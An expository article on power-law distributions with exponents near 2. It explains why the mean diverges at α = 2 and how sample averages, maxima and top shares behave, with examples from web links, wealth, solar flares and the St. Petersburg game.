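# Power-law tails with exponents near 2: where they occur and why the mean can diverge

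## What is a power-law tail, and which exponent is marginal?

A probability distribution has a power-law tail if its large values get rarer as a fixed power of their size. When the exponent is large, very large values hardly affect the average, but as it gets smaller, a handful of them can outweigh all the other observations combined, and eventually the distribution has no finite mean. City populations, word frequencies, private fortunes, battle deaths and the numbers of links to web pages all have roughly power-law tails, many with exponents close to the value at which the mean becomes infinite.

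Human height has no power-law tail. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* uses it as an example of a quantity with a typical size. Most adults are about 180 cm tall, and the tallest and shortest men in the Guinness Book of Records measured 272 cm and 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. The average is therefore a reasonable guess for a stranger's height.

That strategy fails for web pages. *The Graph Structure in the Web* (Meusel, Vigna and colleagues, 2015) analysed 3.5 billion pages from a 2012 crawl. The average page had 36.8 links pointing to it. A fifth of the pages had none (partly, the researchers suspected, because of how the crawler chose its starting points), while about 0.4% had 1,129 or more. Those few pages must have received at least a tenth of all the links, since they contribute at least 0.4% of 1,129, or about 4.5 links, to the average of 36.8. The front pages of YouTube,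 WordPress and Google had the most links.

The number of links pointing to a page is its in-degree, a term from graph theory. In *Graph structure in the web*, Broder, Kumar and colleagues treat pages as nodes and links as arrows between them. The number of arrows leaving a node is its out-degree. Each link adds one to the total in-degree and one to the total out-degree, so the two averages are equal, and both are the number of links divided by the number of nodes. In the spring of 2026, Common Crawl, the foundation that gathered the 2012 crawl, counted 6.3 billion links among 247.3 million hosts (sites such as en.wikipedia.org), or about 25 per host. The average would be the same if every host had 25 incoming links, or if the links fell on hosts at random. In the random case, in-degrees would bunch around the average much as heights do, and the online textbook *Network Science* points out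 that a random network has practically no heavily linked nodes. The real web differs from both of these imaginary ones in the shape of its in-degree distribution.

### The density and the tail probability

Write X for the quantity and p(x) for its density, so that the chance of finding X in a narrow interval of width dx at x is p(x)dx. In a power law the density is proportional to x^(−α), and α is the exponent. Probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes the constant in front:

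p(x) = ((α − 1)/x_min) (x/x_min)^(−α), for x ≥ x_min

Here x_min is the lower cut-off, the size above which the law holds. Adding up the density from x to infinity gives the tail probability, the chance that an observation is larger than x:

P(X > x) = (x/x_min)^(−(α − 1))

The tail probability is also a power law, with an exponent one smaller. At α = 2 it is x_min/x, so one observation in ten exceeds ten times x_min, and one in a million exceeds a million times x_min. If men's heights had this distribution with the median still at 180 cm, x_min would be 90 cm, one man in a hundred would be taller than 90 metres, and one in a million would be taller than 900 km.

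In a power-law tail, doubling the threshold divides the number of observations above it by the same factor whether the threshold is a hundred or a hundred million. At α = 2, that factor is two. Newman proves that power laws are the only distributions whose shape stays the same at every scale, which is why physicists call them scale-free.

In-degrees are whole numbers, so strictly they need a discrete version of the law, in which the probability of the value k is k^(−α) divided by the sum of n^(−α) over all whole numbers n from x_min upwards. The difference from the continuous version is mostly negligible at the large values in a tail, and the conditions for a finite mean or variance are the same.

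### Where the law begins

The function x^(−α) grows without limit as x approaches zero, so a power law can hold only above some lower cut-off, which in real data is usually far above zero. Newman's fits start at 100 citations for scientific papers, 40,000 inhabitants for American cities and $600 million for American fortunes. The 1,129 links mentioned above are the lower cut-off that Meusel and colleagues found for web pages, so their fitted exponent describes 0.4% of the pages. Whether the mean diverges depends on the distribution at very large sizes.

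A definition that ignores the bottom of the distribution comes from Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*. They count a distribution as a power law if

P(X > x) = ℓ(x) x^(−(α − 1))

where ℓ is a "slowly varying" function: for every fixed t > 0, the ratio ℓ(tx)/ℓ(x) approaches 1 as x grows. A constant qualifies, and so does log x. Below any finite threshold, however high, the distribution can have any shape at all. The definition is looser than the pure formula, and at exactly α = 2 the looseness has a price. A tail proportional to 1/x has an infinite mean; a tail proportional to 1/(x (log x)²) has a finite one, although both have α = 2. At every other exponent ℓ has no say in whether the mean is finite.

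Some tails have an upper cut-off, beyond which they fall faster than a power law or stop. Their mean is finite whatever the exponent below the cut-off, which raises the question of what an infinite mean could describe if real quantities have upper limits.

### The straight line on logarithmic axes

Taking logarithms of the density gives

ln p(x) = −α ln x + constant

so a power law plotted with both axes logarithmic is a straight line with slope −α. The tail probability also gives a straight line, with the shallower slope −(α − 1). Newman prefers the second plot, because a histogram has only a few observations in each of its last bins and its right-hand end dissolves into noise.

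For decades, the main evidence researchers offered for a power law was a straight line on logarithmic axes, which is weak evidence. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, remark that one can assert a power law on this basis "if one is feeling particularly bold". The distribution most easily mistaken for a power law is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed. Its density on logarithmic axes is a parabola, and a short enough piece of a parabola looks straight. Newman considers a quantity that is the product of 100 random factors, each typically varying up or down by a factor of about 2.7, and calculates that the curvature would show only over a range of more than four orders of magnitude. Many data sets span less than that. A lognormal always has a finite mean but a power law may not, so two distributions that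 look the same on a plot can differ in whether the mean is finite.

### Three exponents for one tail

A third way to present the same data is to sort the items from largest to smallest and plot size against rank. Exactly r items are at least as large as the item of rank r, counting the item itself, so r divided by the total number of items estimates the tail probability at that item's size. Solving the tail formula for size then gives a size proportional to r^(−1/(α − 1)).

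When Zipf's law holds exactly, size is inversely proportional to rank, so the second-largest item is half the size of the largest and the tenth-largest is a tenth of it. The rank-size slope is then 1, which gives α = 2, the marginal value.

| Convention | The power law | Exponent | Its value at α = 1.8 | Marginal value | Its value at α = 2.2 | Mean infinite when the exponent is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
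| Density exponent | p(x) ∝ x^(−α) | α | 1.8 | 2 | 2.2 | 2 or less |
| Tail exponent | P(X > x) ∝ x^(−(α − 1)) | α − 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 or less |
| Rank-size slope | size ∝ rank^(−1/(α − 1)) | 1/(α − 1) | 1.25 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 or more |

A steeper rank-size slope means a heavier tail, whereas the other two exponents get smaller as the tail gets heavier. The slope equals the extreme value index ξ, which statisticians of rare events estimate and which Voitalov and colleagues convert into a density exponent.

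*The distinct flavors of Zipf's law* (Corral, Serra and Ferrer-i-Cancho, 2019) shows that the conversion between ranks and densities is only approximate for counts. If sizes follow Zipf's law exactly by rank, the share of items with size n is proportional to 1/(n(n + 1)) rather than 1/n². The gap is 9% at n = 10 and 0.1% at n = 1,000, so it matters when fitting small counts but can be ignored far out in the tail.

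The letter α denotes different exponents in different papers. Newman and Clauset and colleagues use it for the density exponent. Voitalov and colleagues, like many statisticians, use it for the tail exponent and write γ for the density exponent. Corral and colleagues use α for the rank-size slope. Confusing these can change whether the mean appears finite. Newman estimates α = 1.80 for the intensity of wars, measured as battle deaths relative to the populations of the countries involved. This is a density exponent, so the fitted law has an infinite mean. A reader who mistook it for a tail exponent would convert it to a density exponent of 2.80 and conclude that the mean was finite. The names also vary in meaning. Adamic's *Zipf, Power-laws, and Pareto* shows that all three terms can refer to the same thing, and Newman treats "Zipf's law" and "Pareto distribution" as synonyms for a power law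 with any exponent. If α is reserved for the density exponent and "Zipf's law" for a rank-size slope of 1, the marginal value is α = 2.

### Mean, median and the four regimes

The mean of a distribution is its expected value, the integral of x p(x) over all sizes. The mean is called infinite, or divergent, when this integral has no finite value. This happens for a power law with α of 2 or less, because each doubling of size adds at least as much to the integral as the doubling before it. The sample mean is always finite, because it is the average of a finite number of observations.

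A quantile is the size below which a given fraction q of the distribution lies, and the median is the quantile for q = 1/2. For a power law, the quantile is x_min (1 − q)^(−1/(α − 1)), so the median is 2^(1/(α − 1)) x_min. Both are finite for every α above 1, even when the mean is infinite.

The mean and median can be far apart even when both exist. At α = 2.1, the median is 1.9 times x_min and the mean is 11 times x_min, and only about 7% of observations exceed the mean. City populations show a similar pattern, though less exactly. The average American city, town or village had 8,226 inhabitants in the 2000 census. Clauset and colleagues consider this figure useless for most purposes because a large part of the population lives in places several orders of magnitude larger.

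The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, has a threshold of its own at α = 3. For a pure power law without an upper cut-off there are four regimes:

- α ≤ 1: no distribution exists, because the probabilities add up to infinity.
- 1 < α ≤ 2: the distribution exists, with a finite median and an infinite mean.
- 2 < α ≤ 3: the mean is finite and the variance infinite.
- α > 3: mean and variance are both finite.

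Newman estimated exponents for twelve quantities reputed to have power-law tails, and the estimates fall in all three regimes. The exponents for solar flares (1.83), wars (1.80) and American family names (1.94) are below 2. Those for word frequencies, website visits, telephone calls, large fortunes and city populations are between 2.09 and 2.40. The other four, including citations and moon craters, are above 3. Newman considers some of the twelve power laws unconfirmed.

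### How near is near?

By convention, an exponent is near the marginal value if it lies between roughly 1.7 and 2.4. This range includes the exponents for eight of Newman's twelve quantities and the exponent of about 2.1 that Broder and colleagues reported for web in-degree.

One reason to consider exponents just above and just below 2 together is that it is often impossible to tell from the data which side of 2 an exponent is on. For a well-behaved sample, the standard error of an estimated exponent is (α − 1)/√n, where n is the number of observations above x_min, so a hundred observations near α = 2 give a standard error of about 0.1. Newman's estimates are 2.09 for large fortunes, with a standard error of 0.04, and 1.80 for wars, with a standard error of 0.09. Each is a little over two standard errors from 2, and these errors don't account for any mistake in choosing x_min or in assuming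 a power law.

Almost everything a person would observe changes gradually as the exponent α passes through 2. When α rises from 1.95 to 2.05, the median falls from 2.07 to 1.94 times x_min, and the 99th percentile falls from 127 to 80 times x_min. The mean goes from infinity to 21 times x_min, yet samples of ordinary size from the two distributions will look much alike, and the average of either sample will depend heavily on its few largest members.

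## Why does the mean diverge at an exponent of 2?

The mean is the integral of x p(x). A power-law density p(x) falls as x^(−α), so x p(x) falls as x^(1 − α). The mean is finite if the area under that curve out to infinity is finite, which requires α > 2.

### The integral

It helps to stop at some large size b and see what happens as b grows. The items between x_min and b contribute

M(b) = (α − 1) x_min^(α − 1) × ∫ x^(1 − α) dx, from x_min to b

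For any α except 2, integrating x^(1 − α) gives x^(2 − α)/(2 − α), so

M(b) = ((α − 1)/(2 − α)) x_min ((b/x_min)^(2 − α) − 1)

If α is above 2, the power 2 − α is negative, and (b/x_min)^(2 − α) shrinks to zero as b grows. What remains is the mean:

mean = ((α − 1)/(α − 2)) x_min, for α > 2

If α is below 2, the power is positive and M(b) grows without limit. At exactly 2, the curve is proportional to 1/x, whose integral is a logarithm, so M(b) = x_min ln(b/x_min), which also grows without limit, but slowly. *Attention Kernels for Learning Maps Between Heavy-Tailed Measures* (2026) includes a proof that distinguishes this logarithmic divergence at the threshold from the much faster power-law divergence beyond it.

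When b is a million times x_min, M(b) is 5.6 x_min at α = 2.2, 13.8 x_min at α = 2 and 59 x_min at α = 1.8. When b is a trillion times x_min, the values are 5.98 x_min, 27.6 x_min and about 1,000 x_min, respectively. M(b) approaches a limit only at α = 2.2, where the limit is 6 x_min.

Newman shows that the same calculation with x^m in place of x gives a finite answer when α is above m + 1. Setting m to 0 and 2 gives the other two thresholds, 1 and 3.

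For whole numbers starting at 1, a sum replaces the integral and the mean is ζ(α − 1)/ζ(α), where ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … is the Riemann zeta function. At α = 2 the numerator is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no finite sum, so the threshold is again 2.

### Counting by doublings

Sorting the items into bins that each cover a doubling of size gives the same threshold with almost no calculus. At α = 2, half of all items lie between x_min and 2 x_min, a quarter between 2 and 4 x_min, an eighth between 4 and 8 x_min, and so on. Each bin has half as many items as the one before, but its items are twice as large on average, so every bin adds the same amount to the mean, x_min ln 2, or about 0.69 x_min. Because there are infinitely many bins, the mean diverges.

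At other exponents, the number of items falls by a factor of 2^(α − 1) per doubling while their size doubles, so each bin contributes 2^(2 − α) times as much as the previous one. That factor is 0.71 at α = 2.5, 0.93 at α = 2.1 and 1.15 at α = 1.8. The contributions form a geometric series, which has a finite sum only when the factor is below 1. Just above α = 2, the series converges slowly. The contribution per bin halves every 1/(α − 2) doublings, which is two at α = 2.5, ten at 2.1 and a hundred at 2.01. A hundred doublings multiply the size by about 10^30.

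The St. Petersburg game, which is three centuries old, has a mean that diverges in the same way. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2^n dollars if that takes n flips. The prize of 2^n dollars has probability 1/2^n, so each possible outcome adds one dollar to the expected winnings. The expected winnings are therefore 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite, although every prize is finite. The chance of winning at least 2^n dollars is 2/2^n, which is a tail with α = 2 that descends in steps.

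The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces the problem to a letter that Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713. In Bernoulli's version, the player rolls a die until a six comes up, and under one of the prize schedules the prize doubles with each roll. The chance of another roll is 5/6, so each round contributes 5/3 as much to the mean as the one before. This matches a power law with α of about 1.26, well inside the infinite-mean range.

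Doublings also explain why α = 2 is the only exponent at which a slowly varying factor in the tail can decide whether the mean is finite. If the tail probability is proportional to 1/(x (log x)²), the kth doubling contributes an amount roughly proportional to 1/k², and the mean is finite because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … has a finite sum. At any other exponent, the contributions from a pure power law shrink or grow by a fixed factor with each doubling. A slowly varying function changes by a factor that approaches 1, so it can't reverse that trend.

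### Which sizes hold most of the total

Solar physicists use this argument to study whether flares heat the corona, the Sun's outer atmosphere, mainly through a few large events or through many tiny ones called nanoflares. If the exponent for flare energy is below 2, each step up in size adds more energy than the last, so the largest flares dominate, while above 2 the smallest do.

*New Trends in Astrophysical Self-Organized Criticality* (Aschwanden, 2025) reports an exponent of 1.8 ± 0.2 for the thermal energies of about 400 large flares, which ranged from roughly 10^27 to 10^32 erg. If a pure power law with α = 1.8 held over that range, flares in the top tenfold interval of energy would supply about 41% of the total energy, and those in the bottom one about 6%.

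Studies of nanoflares, however, have found exponents between 2.2 and 2.9, which would put most of the energy in the smallest events. Aschwanden thinks these steep values depend on an unrealistic assumption that every event has the same depth along the line of sight. If depth grows with width, larger events have more energy than a constant depth implies, and the distribution becomes less steep. Solar physicists still disagree about this.

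Conversely, if every doubling of size holds the same total, α must be 2. *Mass Functions in Fractal Clouds* (2010) uses this to derive an exponent of 2 for interstellar gas clouds. In its model, a cloud consists of N smaller clouds, each of which consists of N smaller ones, and so on. Each level down has N times as many clouds, each with 1/N of the mass, so the total mass is the same at every level. *Universal Scaling Relations in Scale-Free Structure Formation* (2017) gets nearly equal totals from a model in which a small part of the material condenses into final objects at every stage of fragmentation. Its predicted exponent of 2 roughly agrees with the measured mass distributions of stars, star clusters and dark matter halos.

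### How large the mean is near the threshold

The mean can be written as (1 + 1/(α − 2)) x_min, so when α is close to 2, halving its distance from 2 nearly doubles the mean. Small errors in the exponent therefore produce large errors in the mean. Newman's estimate of 2.09 for large American fortunes implies a mean of about 12 times the lower cut-off of $600 million, or $7.3 billion. One standard error lower, at 2.05, the mean is $12.6 billion, and one standard error higher, at 2.13, it is $5.2 billion.

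It matters just as much which items supply the mean. The items larger than x contribute the same integral, starting at x instead of x_min:

((α − 1)/(α − 2)) x_min (x/x_min)^(−(α − 2))

Dividing by the mean leaves a simple expression:

share of the mean from items larger than x = (x/x_min)^(−(α − 2))

The number of items above x falls as x^(−(α − 1)), but their share of the mean falls as x^(−(α − 2)), so the share falls very slowly when α is just above 2. It reaches one tenth at x = 10^(1/(α − 2)) x_min, which means that 90% of the mean comes from items smaller than this.

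| α | Median, in units of x_min | Mean, in units of x_min | 90% of the mean lies below | Items above that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.59 | 3 | 100 x_min | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2.24 | 1.75 | 5.2 | about 15,000 x_min | 1 in 150,000 |
| 2.1 | 1.88 | 11 | 10^10 x_min | 1 in 10^11 |
| 2.01 | 1.99 | 101 | 10^100 x_min | 1 in 10^101 |
| 2 | 2 | infinite | no such size | – |
| 1.8 | 2.38 | infinite | no such size | – |

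At α = 2.5, a few thousand observations will usually include some of the largest items, which together contribute a tenth of the mean. At α = 2.1, a billion observations will almost certainly include none of them. Broder and colleagues reported roughly this exponent for links to web pages. Even if the links followed a pure power law with that exponent, starting at a single link, a tenth of the mean would have to come from pages with more than ten billion incoming links each, and the 2012 crawl contained only 3.5 billion pages. At α = 2.01, the formula gives a finite mean of 101 x_min, but this mean can't be observed in practice because a tenth of it comes from items so rare that no data set will ever contain one.

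The concentration of the total has the same problem. Combining the share formula with the tail probability shows that the largest fraction q of items holds a share q^((α − 2)/(α − 1)) of the total. At α = 2.1, the richest fifth of a population would own 86% of its wealth, by Newman's calculation, and the richest hundredth would own 65.8%. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, simulated samples from this distribution and measured the share of the top 1% in each. The average was 40.5% in samples of a thousand and 60.7% in samples of a hundred million, about five points below the true 65.8%. Samples tend to lack the rarest and largest items, which would raise the top group's share. Taleb and Douady warn that a measured rise in concentration may therefore reflect only a larger sample.

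At α of 2 or less, the share formula breaks down because it divides one infinite integral by another. Newman shows that as the number of items grows, the top 1%, or any other fixed fraction however small, comes to hold nearly the whole total. American family names, with an estimated exponent of 1.94, come fairly close to this limit. About 75% of the population have one of the 15,000 most common names, which are roughly 1% of an estimated 1.5 million.

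### Why the median stays finite

The median changes little as α passes through 2 because it depends only on how many items lie above and below it. If every item larger than 1,000 x_min became a million times larger, the mean would rise enormously and the median would stay the same. The median is 2^(1/(α − 1)) x_min, which becomes large only near α = 1, where the probabilities can no longer sum to 1. It is 4 x_min at α = 1.5 and 1,024 x_min at α = 1.1.

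### Infinite means and undefined means

A simple distribution can have an infinite mean. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives the example of 1/U, where U is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The value of 1/U exceeds x exactly when U is below 1/x, which has probability 1/x. So 1/U follows a pure power law with α = 2 and x_min = 1.

Quantities that can be negative as well as positive raise a further difficulty. Suppose someone stands one metre from an endless straight wall and shines a torch at it in a random direction. The position of the spot, counted as positive to the right and negative to the left, follows the Cauchy distribution, with density

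p(x) = 1/(π(1 + x²))

Far from the centre, this density falls as 1/x² on both sides, so each tail has α = 2. The distance of the spot from the centre is never negative, and its mean is infinite. The signed position has no mean, because its right half contributes plus infinity and its left half minus infinity, and their sum is undefined.

The integral of x p(x) depends on how its limits go to infinity, so the distribution's symmetry does not give it a mean of zero. Integrating from −b to b gives zero for every b, but integrating from −b to 2b and letting b grow gives (ln 2)/π, or about 0.22. A finite mean therefore requires the positive and negative parts of the integral to be finite separately. *Attention Kernels for Learning Maps Between Heavy-Tailed Measures* applies the same requirement to its two-sided power law and does not define the mean as the limit over symmetric ranges.

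Chen and Wang contrast the Cauchy distribution, whose mean is undefined, with the Lévy distribution, which takes only positive values, has α = 1.5, and has an infinite mean. Their general definition of an infinite-mean model covers both, because it requires only that the average absolute size be infinite. Quantities that can't fall below zero, such as link counts, battle deaths and flare energies, have no negative values to subtract, so their mean is always either finite or plus infinity.

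## How does the average of a finite sample behave near the threshold?

Newman's fitted power law for solar flares has an infinite mean, yet the average of the flares on record is finite. Newman explains this by imagining the same measurement repeated many times. Each repetition gives a finite average, but the average of all those averages is the average of one much larger sample, and it grows without limit as repetitions accumulate. Most repetitions must therefore give modest averages while an occasional one gives a huge average, so the average of one sample is a poor guide to the average of the next.

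### The largest of n draws

Near the threshold, a sample's average depends heavily on its largest observation. Out of n independent draws, about n P(X > x) exceed the size x. The largest draw should be near the size that only one draw is expected to exceed:

n (x/x_min)^(−(α − 1)) = 1, so x = x_min n^(1/(α − 1))

The largest of a thousand draws is typically about 100 x_min at α = 2.5, 1,000 x_min at α = 2 and 5,600 x_min at α = 1.8. Below α = 2, the largest draw grows faster than the number of draws.

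The largest draw varies widely around this typical size. At α = 2, the largest of n draws exceeds 10 n x_min in about one sample in ten and is below a third of n x_min in about one in twenty. Newman also finds that the expected value of the largest draw grows at the same rate, n^(1/(α − 1)), but that calculation works only above α = 2. At 2 or below, even a single draw has an infinite expected value, so the largest of several does too, and the formula describes only the typical largest draw.

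### From the largest draw to the average

The same reasoning gives the sizes of the other draws. About p of them exceed the size at which P(X > x) = p/n, so the draw of rank p is roughly x_min (n/p)^(1/(α − 1)). Berkes (2016), in *Paul Lévy, strong approximation and the St. Petersburg paradox*, describes how the French mathematician Paul Lévy used this ordering in 1935 to study sums of random quantities. Adding the draws from the largest downwards gives

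total ≈ x_min n^(1/(α − 1)) × (1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … + 1/n^s), with s = 1/(α − 1)

When α is below 2, s is above 1 and the series in brackets has a finite sum, however many terms it has. At α = 1.8 it adds up to about 4.6, so the largest draw supplies roughly a fifth of the total in a typical sample, whether the sample has a thousand observations or a billion. The total grows as n^(1/(α − 1)), and dividing by n gives

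typical sample mean ∝ n^((2 − α)/(α − 1)), for α < 2

At α = 1.8 the average grows as the 1/4 power of the sample size, so doubling it takes 16 times as much data. At α = 1.9 the power is 1/9, and doubling the average takes 512 times as much data.

The average of a single growing sample drifts downwards for long stretches, because most draws are smaller than the current average, and jumps when a draw sets a new record. Roch's *Laws of large numbers* proves that the average still goes to infinity with probability 1 if the draws are independent and have an infinite mean. The proof caps every draw at some size. The average of the capped draws approaches their finite mean, and the uncapped average can't be lower than the capped one. Raising the cap raises the capped mean without limit, so the uncapped average eventually passes any value.

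### The average at exactly 2

At α = 2 the series becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is close to ln n, so the typical sample mean is about x_min ln n. Doubling that mean requires squaring the sample size, for example by going from a thousand observations to a million.

In *Random Number Generators and Heavy-Tail Distributions*, Feitelson averaged up to ten billion values of 1/u, where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The results depended on the random number generator. One common generator could produce only 32,768 different values, so 1/u could never get very large, and the average levelled off within the first million draws. With a generator that had about two billion possible values, the average started to level off after billions of draws. A third generator, which used 48-bit numbers, kept producing extreme values, and one of them markedly changed the running average about 1.5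 million draws into a run of ten million. Each generator's limited range caps 1/u, so the simulated distribution has a finite mean even though the true distribution of 1/u does not.

The theorem that describes this growth is a weak law of large numbers. For independent draws from a pure power law with α = 2 and x_min = 1,

(X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ)/(n ln n) → 1 in probability

"In probability" means that for any positive tolerance, the chance that the ratio differs from 1 by more than the tolerance goes to zero as n grows. William Feller proved the result for the St. Petersburg game, where the total winnings from n games, divided by n log₂ n, approach 1 in probability. *Generalized St. Petersburg games revisited* (Gut and Martin-Löf, 2015) extends the result to biased coins. It also describes Feller's solution to the fair-price problem, a fee that depends on the number of games played. The fee is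 about $10 a game for a thousand games and $20 a game for a million.

Roch's proof for the St. Petersburg game also works for the power law. The first step is to leave out all draws larger than n ln n. The chance that a sample contains any such draw is at most 1/ln n, which goes to zero. The remaining draws have a mean of ln n + ln ln n, which is ln n to leading order. The variance of their sum, divided by the square of n ln n, is also at most 1/ln n, so the sum stays close to its expected value. Both bounds shrink slowly and are still 7% at a million draws.

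The weak law is limited in two ways. First, it applies only to the ratio of the average to ln n. Roch shows that the difference between the average and some fixed sequence of numbers can go to zero only if n P(|X| > n) goes to zero, and at α = 2 this product stays at 1. For any large n, about one sample in ten contains a draw above 10n, which adds more than 10 to the average. Second, the ratio doesn't converge along a single infinite sequence of draws. The chance that the nth draw exceeds K n ln n is 1/(K n ln n), and these chances add up to infinity for every K. With probability 1, the ratio exceeds any given level infinitely often, although ever more rarely.

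### Slow convergence above 2

When α is above 2, the average does converge to the finite mean, (α − 1)/(α − 2) times x_min. The remaining question is how quickly. For α between 2 and 3, the total varies from sample to sample by about the size of its largest draw, n^(1/(α − 1)), so the average varies by that amount divided by n:

typical error ∝ n^(−(α − 2)/(α − 1)), for 2 < α < 3

At α = 2.1 the error shrinks as n^(−1/11), so halving it takes 2^11, or 2,048, times as much data. When α is above 3, the variance is finite. The combined effect of many ordinary draws, which grows as √n, then outweighs the effect of the largest draw, so four times as much data halves the error.

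| α | Typical behaviour of the average | Extra data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | grows as n | 2 times, to double the average |
| 1.8 | grows as n^(1/4) | 16 times, to double the average |
| 1.9 | grows as n^(1/9) | 512 times, to double the average |
| 2 | grows as ln n | squaring n doubles the average |
| 2.1 | error falls as n^(−1/11) | 2,048 times, to halve the error |
| 2.2 | error falls as n^(−1/6) | 64 times, to halve the error |
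| 2.5 | error falls as n^(−1/3) | 8 times, to halve the error |
| above 3 | error falls as n^(−1/2) | 4 times, to halve the error |

The table is nearly symmetrical around α = 2. Over any practical range of sample sizes, an average that grows as n^(1/9) is hard to distinguish from one whose error falls as n^(−1/11), because both change so little.

### What shape do the fluctuations have?

By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent draws from a distribution with finite variance is nearly normal. A more general theorem also covers infinite variance. Suppose we shift and rescale the sum of n independent draws by amounts that depend only on n, and the distribution of the result approaches a limit as n grows. Unless that limit is a single point, it must be a stable law, a family that includes the normal distribution. A distribution is stable if the sum of several independent draws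 from it has the same shape as one draw, apart from a shift and a change of scale.

For a power law on positive values with α below 3, the sum of n draws approaches a limiting distribution after a suitable number is subtracted and the result is divided by n^(1/(α − 1)), which is roughly the size of the largest draw. According to Berkes, Lévy subtracted nothing when α was below 2 and n times the mean when α was above 2. At α = 2, the number to subtract is x_min n ln n. The limit is a stable law with the greatest possible skew to the right, and its right tail has the same exponent as the draws. Adding more data therefore never makes the errors follow the symmetrical bell curve that most textbook confidence intervals assume.

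Lévy found the exact condition for a normal limit. Boris Gnedenko and Wolfgang Doeblin independently found the condition for the other stable laws, which is much more demanding because the tail has to be very close to a true power law all the way out. The St. Petersburg game fails this condition because its tail descends in steps. The average winnings over n games, minus log₂ n, never settle into one distribution. As n rises from one power of two to the next, the distribution passes through a family of shapes and returns to roughly its original shape.

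Few stable laws have a simple formula, but Chen and Wang list three that do: the normal, Cauchy and Lévy distributions. The average of n draws from the Cauchy distribution has the same distribution as a single draw. For the Lévy distribution, which has α = 1.5, the average of n draws has the same distribution as n times a single draw, so trying to spread such risks by averaging makes them worse.

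### Why do most samples understate the mean?

When α is above 2, items larger than x supply a fraction (x/x_min)^(−(α − 2)) of the mean. Putting the size of the typical largest draw into this formula gives the fraction of the mean that lies beyond it:

n^(−(α − 2)/(α − 1))

At α = 2.1, values above the typical sample maximum contribute 53% of the true mean for a sample of a thousand, 28% for a million and 15% for a billion. A typical sample contains none of these values, so its average is too low. The true mean is 11 x_min, but the median sample average is about 6 x_min for a thousand observations, 8.4 x_min for a million and 9.6 x_min for a billion.

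The sample mean is still unbiased, so its expected value equals the true mean at every sample size. Most samples have averages below the true mean (11 x_min at α = 2.1), but the rare samples that include an extremely large value have averages far enough above it to compensate. By the stable law, the chance that the average exceeds the true mean approaches (α − 2)/(α − 1) as n grows, which is one in three at α = 2.5 and one in eleven at α = 2.1. Even a single observation exceeds the mean 7% of the time at α = 2.1, so collecting a million observations hardly changes the odds of an overestimate, although it makes the typical underestimate smaller.

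Agreement between sample averages is weak evidence that they are close to the true mean. If five teams each collected a large independent sample from a distribution with α = 2.1, all five averages would be below the true mean about 62% of the time.

### How much data does a fat-tailed average need?

The rates above describe very large samples. For samples of practical size, Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, proposes a measure called κ (kappa), which also has a chapter in the book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). Let D(n) be the expected absolute difference between the sum of n draws and its expected value. Then κ is the number for which

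D(n)/D(1) = n^(1/(2 − κ))

For normal draws, D(n) grows as √n and κ is 0. If D(n) grew as fast as n, κ would be 1 and averaging would not reduce the error. κ requires a finite mean but not a finite variance, so it is defined for any α above 2. As n grows, the κ of a power law approaches 3 − α when α is between 2 and 3, and 0 when α is larger.

Taleb calculated κ for pure power laws over the first hundred draws. Converting κ back into the error of an average shows what a hundred observations achieve:

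| α | κ over the first 100 draws | κ as n grows without limit | Expected error of an average of 100, compared with one draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal distribution | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.281 | 0 | 15% |
| 3 | 0.449 | 0 | 19% |
| 2.5 | 0.631 | 0.5 | 29% |
| 2.25 | 0.771 | 0.75 | 42% |

Taleb considers the normal approximation unreliable when κ is above 0.15. By that standard, a hundred draws are too few even at α = 4, where the variance is finite and the central limit theorem applies.

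Taleb also converts κ into sample sizes. For its average to be as stable as that of 30 normal observations, a Student distribution (symmetric and bell-shaped, with power-law tails) with α = 4 needs 120 observations, and a one-sided power law with the same exponent needs 543. Two distributions with the same exponent can differ this much because the bell shape dampens variation near the centre. By his calculation, a power law with α = 2.14, which roughly corresponds to the popular rule that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth, needs more than a billion.

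These sample sizes are too high. They come from an approximation in which n normal observations correspond to n^(1/(1 − κ)) fat-tailed ones. But by Taleb's own definition the error of an average is D(n)/n, which falls as n^(−(1 − κ)/(2 − κ)), so the equivalent number is n^((2 − κ)/(2(1 − κ))). Matching 30 normal observations then takes about 45 from the Student distribution, 70 from the power law with α = 4 and still something like a million in the 80/20 case.

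The sample mean can also converge slowly when every moment is finite. Taleb shows that κ for a lognormal distribution is near 0 when the logarithm has a small standard deviation and approaches 1 as that standard deviation grows. The sample mean of a broad enough lognormal therefore converges as slowly as that of a power law just above the threshold, and Taleb concludes that the old argument over whether wealth is lognormal or follows a power law has little practical significance.

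### Why measured top shares depend on sample size

The top fraction P of a power-law population holds a share P^((α − 2)/(α − 1)) of the total, so at α = 2.1 the top half holds about 94%. Newman's estimated exponents for websites and cities imply that the top 20% of websites get about two-thirds of all visits and that the largest 10% of American cities house about 60% of the population.

These are shares in the distribution itself, and measured shares are usually lower. In Taleb and Douady's simulations at α = 2.1, the median share of the top 1% in samples of a thousand was only 36.8%, against a true 65.8%. The measured share is low because the sample average is usually low. The bottom 99% hold 34.2% of the true total, and a sample of a thousand measures their wealth fairly well because none of them is extremely rich. But the sample's total is typically only about 55% of what the true mean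 implies, so the bottom 99% appear to hold 34.2/55, or 62%, which leaves 38% for the top 1%. The measured shares also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points among samples of a thousand and still almost 5 points among samples of a hundred million.

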